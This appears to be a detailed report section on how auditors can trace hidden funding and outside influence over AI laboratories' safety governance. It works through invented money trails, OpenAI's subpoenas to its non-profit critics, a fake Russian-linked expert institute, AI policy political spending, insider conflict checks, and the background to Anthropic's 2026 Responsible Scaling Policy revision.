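- A donor gives to a charity, which passes the money on under its own name.
- A sponsor works through a front group.
- A marketing agency pays influencers to present a client's arguments as their own opinions.
- A litigation funder pays the lawyers in a case that somebody else brings.
- A consultancy hires an academic to write a paper without telling her who the client is.
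- A false expert body borrows the names and work of real researchers.

Charities, agencies, consultancies and litigation funders also do plenty of legitimate work, and a donor may want privacy only to avoid further requests for money. So an auditor has to find out who paid, what they paid for, and whether anyone hid the payment on purpose.

### What the public records show

In the United States the main records are these, with company ownership also covering Britain:

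| Record | What it shows | How late it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit tax returns | Income, spending, officers, larger grants to other American organisations | 4½ months after the financial year ends, or 10½ with an extension | The names of most donors |
| Election-spending reports | Donors to political committees, and whom the committees pay | From a day or two to about seven months | The people behind a non-profit or company that donates |
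| Lobbying reports | The client, the bills and the amount spent | 20 days after each quarter | Most of the client's funders, and campaigns aimed at the public |
| Foreign-agent register | Contracts, payments and published material | 10 days after an agreement, then every six months | Anyone who qualifies for an exemption or simply doesn't register |
| Company ownership | In Britain, people who control more than 25 per cent; in most American states, no owners at all | Usually weeks | Stand-ins who hold shares for someone else |
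| Court disclosures | Parent companies, sometimes funders, and whatever evidence the parties file | Months or years | Sealed documents, and questions nobody asked |

Tax returns are the best place to start, but it helps to search the donors' returns. A public charity can remove donors' names from the copy it publishes, but a private foundation has to list every grant it makes, so a foundation's return may show a grant to a critic even if the critic's published return doesn't name the foundation. The delay is a serious problem, since a gift received in January 2026 may not appear until November 2027 if the charity uses the calendar year and takes the full extension. Groups with income of $50,000 or less can file a short notice that contains no accounts.

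Election reports list donors who give more than $200, but a donor may be a company formed a month earlier, and finding its owner is often impossible. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report their owners to the government. Even under that rule, the public could not have searched the reports.

In the federal appeals courts, an outside group that files a brief supporting one side generally has to say whether that side helped write or pay for it. Lower federal courts have no such nationwide rule. The appeals courts' rule may also not cover someone who pays for a group's general work but not for the brief itself.

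### An invented trail through two intermediaries

Suppose an investor in a rival laboratory wants to discredit the outside evaluator that tests an AI company's models. In February 2026 she puts $2 million into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that lets her recommend where the money goes. In April the charity grants $1.8 million to a technology policy fund at her recommendation. In June the policy fund gives $600,000 to Release Watch, a small campaign group. In September Release Watch publishes a report that calls the evaluator incompetent.

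| Payment | Amount | What the tax returns show |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to charity | $2 million | Part of $900 million in donations, without the donors' names |
| Charity to policy fund | $1.8 million | Both names and the amount |
| Policy fund to Release Watch | $600,000 | Both names and the amount |

An auditor who started from Release Watch could trace the money back to the policy fund and then to the charity, but could not identify the investor among the charity's thousands of other donors. The auditor might have to wait eight to 14 months after the report came out to trace even that much, because all three organisations would have until May 2027 to file, or until November with an extension.

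Knowing the investor's name would still not show how much of her money reached Release Watch. She gave $1.8 million of the $6 million the policy fund took in that year, or 30 per cent. Applying that share to the $600,000 Release Watch received gives $180,000, but this is only a convenient way to divide the sum. The true figure could be anything from nothing to the full $600,000. If the other donors had reserved all but $100,000 of their money for other projects, and the policy fund had no savings, at least $500,000 must have come from her.

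The recommendation that she sent to the charity in April is the document most likely to settle the question. It would identify her account and might state a purpose. If she wrote "for Release Watch's work on evaluators", the trail would be complete, but if she wrote "general support", the auditor would need her correspondence with the policy fund. The charity has no duty to show either to a stranger, so the auditor could only ask Release Watch for its grant agreement and hope to find the original donor named there.

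### Funding is not the same as direction

A completed money trail shows that a funder paid a group, but not that the funder told the group what to write or when to publish it. Funders look for people who already agree with them, so we should expect the two to agree even if they never discussed the report.

Better evidence of control would be a contract that lets the funder approve publications, a draft containing the funder's edits, or a payment due when the report is published. Suppose the grant agreement required Release Watch to publish before 15 September, and the company's board was to vote on the 17th on renewing the evaluator's contract. The funder would have controlled the timing even if the group's staff chose every word.

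The auditor should look just as hard for evidence that the funder is not in control. If Release Watch had made the same criticisms in 2024, the grant probably paid for a longer report without changing Release Watch's opinion. Public criticism of the funder would also be evidence against control, though a careful sponsor might tolerate some of it.

The donor and the group may deserve different verdicts. If the investor hid her role to get rid of the evaluator, she ran an influence operation. The staff of Release Watch may not have known, and the evaluator may be as bad as they say.

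### Why OpenAI subpoenaed its critics

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas, a tool few auditors have, to demand documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists them as Encode, the Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Ekō. Encode had three full-time staff, and the Midas Project's only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston.

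OpenAI had reason to think Musk was looking for allies. *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a text message of 3 February 2025 in which Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg about bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property "with me and some others". Musk's group made its bid a week later, without Zuckerberg.

Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in court. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the brief and Encode's incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". Kwon was looking for ties to competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in those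 competitors.

Those questions were reasonable, but the evidence behind them was weak. Musk's messages show that he wanted a partner for a takeover, but they don't show that he was paying campaigners. Encode's brief had an obvious innocent explanation. As thezvi argues, an AI safety group would oppose a restructuring that it expected to weaken the non-profit's control, no matter who was suing.

### What OpenAI asked for

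Kwon published the nine requests to Encode, and thezvi reproduces them. Five concerned contacts with Musk, his companies or other named parties, or money from Musk. One concerned bids for OpenAI. The other three were much wider:

- documents that would identify every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or possible changes to it
- all documents about SB 53, the California AI transparency bill that Encode was supporting

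Kwon replied that "all" is standard subpoena language and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate to narrow it. That fairly describes litigation between large companies, so the broad wording is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The request about SB 53 is harder to defend, because a lawyer looking for Musk's money would need Encode's correspondence with Musk, not its discussions with legislators about a bill that OpenAI also wanted to change. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill, but Goldman reports that the company had asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks.

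The demands to the Midas Project could have harmed oversight more directly. Johnston said they amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public to whom his group had spoken about the restructuring. According to Field, the group's report on OpenAI drew on confidential conversations with former staff. People who know about a failure inside a laboratory may keep quiet if they expect the laboratory to obtain their names.

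OpenAI used its own name throughout, so this was open pressure rather than an influence operation. The pretext test still applies, and the three broad requests went further than the company's stated reason required. Some of its staff were uneasy. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but publicly objected to the company's tactics.

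### The denials and the clues

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk didn't fund the group and had never spoken to it. Johnston gave a similar answer for the Midas Project. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston had also said Musk ran his AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Someone secretly working for Musk could have said that as cover, but Johnston more likely meant it. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk.

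The Future of Life Institute is different because Musk did once fund it. He gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, and both announced the gift at the time. The gift explains why OpenAI's lawyers named the institute in their requests to Encode, but it is poor evidence that Musk directed anyone's campaign ten years later.

Nobody has checked the denials against the groups' records. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and that OpenAI never responded. Kwon said that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. An auditor can learn very little from the refusal, since a group with nothing to hide would still have wanted to protect its donors and its conversations with legislators.

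Public records could have answered only part of OpenAI's question. Johnston pointed out that the Midas Project's tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, which rules out a large gift in 2024 but not in 2025, when the fight over the restructuring was at its height. Kwon also thought it suspicious that the group had appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied in October 2025 that it was 19 months old, which would put its founding in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit. Kwon was roughly right about the date, but a new watchdog might well appear when a famous lawsuit draws attention to its subject.

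CANI's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, which led OpenAI to suspect a connection with Musk. But according to The Decoder, the owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street's former name. An auditor who finds a suggestive name in a company register should ask the owners about it before citing it in a legal document.

### What it cost and what the courts decided

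The subpoenas burdened the recipients even though they handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston told Field that every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This is only his account, and the insurers may have had other concerns about a one-person watchdog. If he is right, a group can be refused insurance because of an unproven suspicion.

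The courts have not settled who funded the non-profits. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Later that month, Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that a magistrate judge had for now blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's part in it. That decision concerned timing and scope and didn't clear or condemn any of the groups.

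The same month, another judge let OpenAI pursue its own claims that Musk had harassed the company. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025) lists his press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "sham bid" as the subjects of those claims, but not secret payments to non-profits.

Musk's case failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jurors also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk himself had acted improperly. That argument was about his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so a ruling on it would not have addressed the non-profits. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

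OpenAI still maintains on its website that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign, and that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. According to Fortune (2025), Meta told the court that its documents could contain no evidence of coordination because it had not joined the bid. But two people can discuss a bid that only one of them makes, and messages between Musk and Zuckerberg later showed that they had at least arranged to talk. Whether this amounts to coordination depends on what they said on the phone.

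### When compulsory disclosure is worth using

Compulsory disclosure can produce documents that no register contains, such as the investor's recommendation in the invented trail. OpenAI got the most from Musk, the suspected sponsor, who revealed in sworn answers that he had approached Zuckerberg, according to a court filing reported by CTV News. OpenAI's subpoenas to the non-profits have produced no public evidence that Musk or Meta funded any of them.

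It therefore makes sense to start with the possible donor. One donor's records can reveal payments to many groups, and a billionaire can afford the lawyers. A critic should face a legal demand only when there is some evidence of a payment, and the demand should cover only that payment. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

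Most auditors will have to rely on a voluntary question, such as "Since 1 January 2024, have you received $5,000 or more, directly or through an intermediary, from any of the following people or companies?" Someone independent of the laboratory should receive the answer and tell the laboratory only whether it was yes or no. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk if OpenAI had simply asked.

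A group can also answer "no" honestly and be wrong. Release Watch could truthfully say that it knew of no money from the investor, because the policy fund never mentioned her. The auditor should ask any large intermediary that funds the group the same question.

### How to recognise a false expert body

Sometimes an auditor can tell that an organisation is fake without finding out who pays for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia.

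OpenAI's investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't say whether they chose the sample at random. If they did, probably at least about four-fifths of all such articles were copies. Some carried the wrong author's name. For example, an article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the website credited it to a real Australian professor of food science and used her photograph.

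The wording of an article about Germany also hinted at its origin. The article mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", meaning the three parties that Germans call the traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so somebody had probably used software to translate the text from one of them.

Outsiders could make several other checks. The website listed at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. The institute named no founder or leader, and its angry rebuttal of the press coverage was unsigned. The Council cites Meta's finding that the operators had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

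OpenAI needed its own logs to connect the institute with Russia. The people promoting it wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, hid their location and asked for posts that showed no sign of a Russian author. But OpenAI could not say who ran the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but their relationship to the operators is unknown. The evidence that the institute was a fake expert body is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who controlled it.

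Its reach was small. Most posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. A false institute aimed at a laboratory might need only one reader. Suppose an unfamiliar "centre for model assurance" sends a safety committee a ranking of outside evaluators, and the company's current evaluator comes last. Before anyone relies on it, the auditor can:

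1. write to five of the listed experts at addresses found elsewhere
2. search for distinctive sentences from ten of the centre's papers
3. ask the claimed partners whether they are partners
4. find out who leads the centre, who pays for it and when it registered its website
5. recalculate part of the ranking from the data it claims to use

The first three checks take perhaps a day and would probably have exposed the Burke Institute. They would be less useful against the fake Latin American think-tank that OpenAI described in October, because its employees were real and did their own research. The fourth check matters most for an organisation like that, but the evidence may be in a foreign company register or a payroll account that the auditor can't see.

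### Political money in AI policy

Much of the money in AI policy is at least partly disclosed. The largest known effort on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It had raised more than $100 million by the time The Decoder covered it in 2025. The Decoder presents it as part of OpenAI's growing political influence, but its best-known backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's backing doesn't show that OpenAI funded the PAC, so OpenAI's critics would need evidence that the company itself paid or gave instructions, just as OpenAI needed evidence that Musk had paid Encode.

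The other side has large donors too. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI regulation and candidates who favour it. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded many groups concerned with AI safety, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so O'Leary's question about shares in a competitor applies to groups he funds.

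| Organisation | What is public | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Its donors and payments, in election reports | Whether a donor chose its targets or messages |
| Build American AI, its affiliated non-profit | The affiliation | The names and shares of its donors |
| Public First Action | Anthropic's gift | Its other donors, and any conditions on Anthropic's money |
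| Horizon Institute | Coefficient Giving's published grants | Whether the funder influenced placements or advice |

None of this public information establishes a hidden payment or a funder's control. But either could go undetected at Build American AI or Public First Action, because neither group has to publish its donors' names. An auditor who asks one group for a donor list should ask the other for a list covering the same period, with the same minimum donation.

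Payments to influencers are harder to follow. American consumer rules require people to disclose when a company pays them to endorse its product, but they don't clearly cover an opinion about a bill. Federal election rules generally don't require influencers to say that a campaign paid for a post. Suppose a political committee pays a marketing agency $300,000, and the agency pays 25 influencers $8,000 each to argue that outside safety tests help China. The committee's report would list $300,000 for "digital consulting" without naming the influencers.

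The agency's contracts would show who received the $200,000. Its instructions to the influencers would be even more useful because they would show whether the client supplied the arguments and posting dates. An auditor without legal power can sometimes get a copy from people who turned down the agency's offer or never replied. If an agency approaches 100 people to recruit 25, there are 75 such people.

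## Checking insiders and tracing how a governance decision was reached

An outsider who wants to weaken a laboratory's oversight may find it cheaper to approach one insider than to fund a campaign group. The outsider could influence directors, trustees, safety staff or outside evaluators through their savings, careers or families. An auditor who finds such an approach then has the harder job of finding out whether it changed a decision.

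### How outsiders reach insiders

| Route | Invented example | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A trustee's family company owns shares in a chip supplier | Compare her declaration with company registers and securities filings |
| Job offer | A rival courts the head of testing during a release review | Establish when the rival first approached him and what he signed afterwards |
| Consultancy | A cloud provider pays a director for "strategic advice" | Read the contract and ask to see the advice |
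| Gift | A lender donates to a director's favourite charity | Compare the gift register with the charity's published accounts |
| Threat | Someone threatens to publish a researcher's medical history | Keep the original message and ask colleagues about similar ones |
| Foreign recruitment | An overseas "institute" pays for harmless reports, then asks for internal ones | Find out who runs the institute and take the case to the security authorities |

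Most of these checks start from a conflict declaration, a form on which a decision-maker lists interests that could affect her judgement. A form that asks only about current employment will miss a job a supplier has promised her for next year. The declaration should also cover the past two years, her household, and anything she expects to receive.

The auditor then compares the insider's answers with records she doesn't control, such as company registers, funding statements in academic papers, conference biographies and court documents. A matching name may belong to someone else, so the auditor asks her about it. Many omissions have innocent explanations, such as shares in a pension fund she never looks at. It is harder to explain an interest that she moved into a relative's name shortly before filling in the form.

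Declarations are of little use if nobody acts on them. Suppose a director declares on 4 March that a cloud provider pays her $60,000 a year, and on 18 March the board votes on whether to delay a model that the provider is waiting to resell. She should have recused herself, meaning withdrawn from the matter, but the recusal log is empty and the minutes show that she voted. If the board voted six to one, her vote did not change the result, but her arguments may have influenced other directors.

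An outsider can also benefit from a recusal. Just before a release vote, a supplier could buy a firm that a strict director advises, to force her to recuse herself. In early October 2026, when Anthropic's board had three directors elected by its trust and three others, a single recusal would have given one side a majority. The log should therefore record when each conflict arose and who created it.

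A narrow rule requires decision-makers to file a report within three working days when an outsider offers a benefit, makes a threat, or asks for a change to a pending safety decision. Decision-makers talk to outsiders every day, so if they had to report every conversation, nobody would read the notes. Notes of sensitive calls can also protect the insider. For example, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a military supplier, about Claude's use in an operation. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, but Anthropic denied having expressed concern. A note of the employee's exact words, written that day, would have helped to show who was right.

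People who are leaving can often speak more freely. In a departure interview, someone from outside their chain of command should ask who first approached them about the new job, when, and whether anyone ever pressed them to change a test result. They may say more in a second conversation six months later, because by then they no longer need a reference.

The auditor should ask evaluators similar questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bars an outside reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff. These minimum rules don't mention a stake in a competitor, which could give a reviewer a reason to be too harsh, so the auditor should ask about ties to the developer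 and stakes in its competitors.

### What the known insider cases concerned

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer concerned theft, and nothing in it suggests an attempt to influence a safety decision. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. A conflict declaration should have asked about both companies, but someone stealing files would probably have lied on it. Outside records would have been more useful, since Ding presented his start-up at an investor event in Beijing.

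Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar accusation in 2025, when it sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential files before starting a job at OpenAI.

The clearest example of recruitment by a foreign state is Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, and he later received about $300,000 through a relative's bank account abroad. The Saudis wanted private information about users who criticised their government, not a change in how Twitter governed itself. Still, a gift register and a question about household finances might have revealed the watch and the relative's account.

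Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed a connection closer to governance. In February 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was advising OpenAI, messaged him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing. She joined its board in 2020, had twins with Musk in 2021, and left the board in 2023. Her message was about information and came two years before she had a vote, so it isn't evidence that she changed a decision for him. The case shows why a declaration should cover family ties and former employers as well as shares.

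No public case shows an outsider secretly recruiting a director, trustee or safety officer to weaken an AI company's oversight. The theft cases are good evidence that outsiders can recruit insiders, but they provide little evidence of how often outsiders use insiders to influence decisions.

### Limits on checking people

Checks on insiders can turn into surveillance of the people most likely to notice a safety failure. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders". Such logs could help to catch another Ding, but a manager could also use them to find out who was gathering evidence against the company. An insider audit therefore needs limits that the company sets before it starts:

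- It covers only people who can make or change a decision on the exposure map, and only interests connected with those decisions.
- It leaves out private messages, medical records and personal bank accounts unless the person agrees or a court orders disclosure.
- It asks everyone in the same role the same questions, whatever their nationality.
- It has no access to the names of people who have reported wrongdoing.
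- It does not treat disagreement with management as an indicator.

Investigators can read too much into paperwork. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding ties to China in a grant application. They dropped the case a year later because they could no longer prove it.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose between recipients, and promises to protect them from retaliation. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, at least one recipient must be a director. Schuett suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. This is a good idea if a different team checks insiders for conflicts. Otherwise, a researcher would have to take her complaint to the people investigating her.

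Dissent can look suspicious to someone searching for a rival's agent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". He had previously worked at OpenAI, a competitor. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Coxon's fears were evidently common enough inside the company that outside influence is not needed to explain them.

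### Six steps for tracing a decision

Outside pressure can change a decision without leaving a payment or a threat for anyone to find. To test whether it did, an auditor can:

1. put the old and new wording side by side and mark exactly what changed
2. find the first message that proposed the change and the first draft that contained it
3. find out when the people who could approve it came to support it
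4. list every plausible explanation, including those that reflect well on the company
5. write down what each explanation predicts before opening the internal files
6. look for similar decisions at companies that did not face the same pressure

Auditors should write down their predictions before reading the documents, since almost any document can seem to fit an explanation they already favour. Interviews should come after the documents, because people who have spent months defending a decision often remember supporting it earlier than they did.

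### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that general pledge on 24 February 2026. Three days later, the government ordered its measures against Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of Claude.

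Under the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the situation it thinks most likely to cause trouble, where a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

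It is unclear how much this weakened oversight. The pause pledge was the policy's strongest restraint, but Anthropic could always amend it. Version 3.0 also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models create the risk anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

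### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, with simple tests no longer able to show that a model's biological risks were low but not showing that they were high either. Second, the political climate had become hostile to regulation. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against model theft was "currently not possible".

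Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, published a longer defence on the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement about risk. Staff felt enormous pressure to find that a model was not too capable for its safeguards, because otherwise the company might have to stop work. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thought that pausing alone would help less careful competitors and look alarmist while the evidence of danger was still unclear.

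He wrote that he first pushed for the change in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. That date is the most useful part of his account for judging outside influence, because the Department of War did not make its demand until that autumn.

### How critics read it

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to Pentagon pressure, calling it the "elephant in the room" that neither Anthropic's announcement nor an accompanying interview had mentioned. The omission is weak evidence of a connection, because a company in a tense negotiation would probably have kept the pressure out of its announcement whether or not the two were related.

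AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* presented the change as part of a longer trend of AI companies weakening their safety commitments as the profits at stake grow. On this reading, the pressure came from the market, and Anthropic would have dropped the pledge even without the Pentagon's involvement.

In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco quote an unnamed source who called the change "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks. The source may well have been right, but readers can't tell who the source worked for or how they knew. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggested the company was thinking more about safety than competition. But he also said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", so the two motives are hard to separate.

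### What the dates can and cannot show

The policy took effect on 24 February. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the same date for the Secretary of War's ultimatum to Anthropic. Duffy and Eadicicco also give that date for the ultimatum in one paragraph but put it a day before the policy change in another, which is a reason to take dates from original documents when the order of events matters.

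Whichever day is right, the ultimatum cannot have produced the text, because Anthropic published the policy together with a risk report and a plan for future safety work, and Karnofsky had already shown previews to people who gave him private feedback. But the pressure began well before the ultimatum. On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) described "months of difficult negotiations", which was long enough for somebody to have rewritten a draft.

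The timing of the policy's release hardly favours pressure over coincidence, because both explanations make it about equally unlikely. If Anthropic could have released the policy in any of 26 weeks, the chance of its falling in the same week as the ultimatum by coincidence was about 4 per cent. Pressure that began in the autumn wouldn't make that week much likelier, since an Anthropic that wanted to please the department could have changed the policy in December, or held it back to offer as part of a deal.

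Karnofsky's account is better evidence, but he was defending his own work, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also says when he started arguing for a change, but not when anyone first drafted a version without the pledge. Anthropic issued two more versions of the policy after he started, in March and May 2025. Both kept the pledge, so he had not yet persuaded the company. Something persuaded it between May 2025 and February 2026, and the department made its demand during that period.

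### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction about the drafts | Prediction about the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A redesign planned since early 2025 | The pledge disappears before the autumn | Directors discuss vague thresholds and unreachable safeguards |
| Commercial competition | Changes follow rivals' launches or talks with investors | Directors discuss lost revenue or a lost lead |
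| A model in development might have triggered a pause | The pledge disappears soon after internal test results | Directors discuss that model |
| The department's pressure changed the policy | The pledge disappears, or a stalled draft revives, after the demand | Directors discuss the dispute when approving the policy |
| The department's pressure changed only the release date | The text is final before the ultimatum | Someone moves the date at short notice |

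Several of these explanations could be true at once. Karnofsky might have designed the policy for his own reasons while directors supported it for commercial ones.

The policy's content is weak evidence against the department's pressure having caused the change. The two military restrictions that the department wanted lifted are not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic publicly refused to lift them two days after version 3.0 took effect. A company giving in to the department would more likely have lifted those restrictions. Anthropic might have hoped that a looser safety policy would improve its relations with the administration generally, but no public evidence supports this.

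The government had some influence in a broader sense, because Anthropic openly cited the anti-regulatory climate as a reason. But a company that changes its plans because a law never came is adapting to circumstances, not giving way to a demand. Karnofsky adds that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and that this did not prompt the revision.

Other companies offer a rough comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its own framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This was months before the department made its demand of Anthropic, so competition can lead a company to loosen its commitments without that pressure. Changes made after the autumn are less useful for comparison because, according to Axios, the department was pressing four leading laboratories for the same terms.

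Later events weakly support the same conclusion. On 26 March a judge suspended the government's measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions by 8 July, and the latest still had its appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic had changed the policy only to appease the department, it had less reason to keep the change after going to court. But restoring a pledge to pause would have been commercially costly, whatever the original motive.

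On balance, the public evidence suggests that the redesign began before the dispute, partly because of competition. It is still unclear whether the department's pressure helped win the board's approval or influenced the release date.

### The documents that would settle it

The most useful document would be the earliest dated draft without the pause pledge. If Anthropic has one from July 2025, the department's autumn demand cannot have inspired the change. If the earliest is from December, the demand could have inspired it, and Karnofsky would need to explain what he had been proposing for the previous ten months.

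An early draft would not be enough to rule out outside pressure, because pressure can also revive a stalled proposal. Suppose the July draft sat untouched until January, and the board then approved it within two weeks. The auditor would need the board's minutes to find out what had changed. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. That should leave records in at least three places, and the trustees' copies are particularly useful because management doesn't control them.

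Emails from the people who commented on previews could provide another check, because they would show what the draft contained on a given date and nobody at Anthropic could have altered them afterwards. If an outside reviewer has a September 2025 copy that lacks the pledge, the auditor can rely on it even if the company's own file history is incomplete.

### What a decision register should contain

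An auditor would have much less to reconstruct if the company had kept a decision register, a file of records that staff write before they act on each important decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose one for AI laboratories. Their concern is human control over AI rather than outside influence, but the same record would serve both purposes. It covers five matters, which can be applied to version 3.0:

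| Entry | What is public about version 3.0 | What a full record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | Anthropic's account of ambiguous tests, and RAND's report on security | The papers that the directors read |
| Who challenged the decision beforehand | Karnofsky mentions debate among staff about the new safety plan | Each objection, its date and the written reply |
| Who decided | The bodies that the rules require | The votes and the trust's advice |
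| Whether anyone could still stop or undo it | Anthropic can amend the policy | What would lead the company to restore the pledge |
| What happened afterwards | Later versions and risk reports | Whether any project continued that the old policy would have paused |

To detect outside influence, the register also needs to record the date of the first draft, the interests and recusals of everyone who took part, any outsider who asked for the change, and the alternatives the company rejected. It should cover smaller, earlier decisions too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An outsider who persuaded one manager to call an incident minor might never need to approach the board.

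Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to read the full record, while the public would get a summary that names the person responsible and says whether anyone challenged the decision. Only the supervisor would see the challengers' names, so a junior employee could object without risking her career. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name that person. Access to the full record needs to be tightly restricted, because a list of who can approve what, and who had doubts, would help an outsider choose whom to approach. They acknowledge this danger but leave open exactly how much to publish.

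The proposal draws on older practices, such as pilots' checklists and bank supervision, and nobody has yet tested it at an AI laboratory. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They openly describe how it could fail, for example if staff log an objection only after the decision, so that the record makes it look as if someone listened when it was too late for the objection to change anything.

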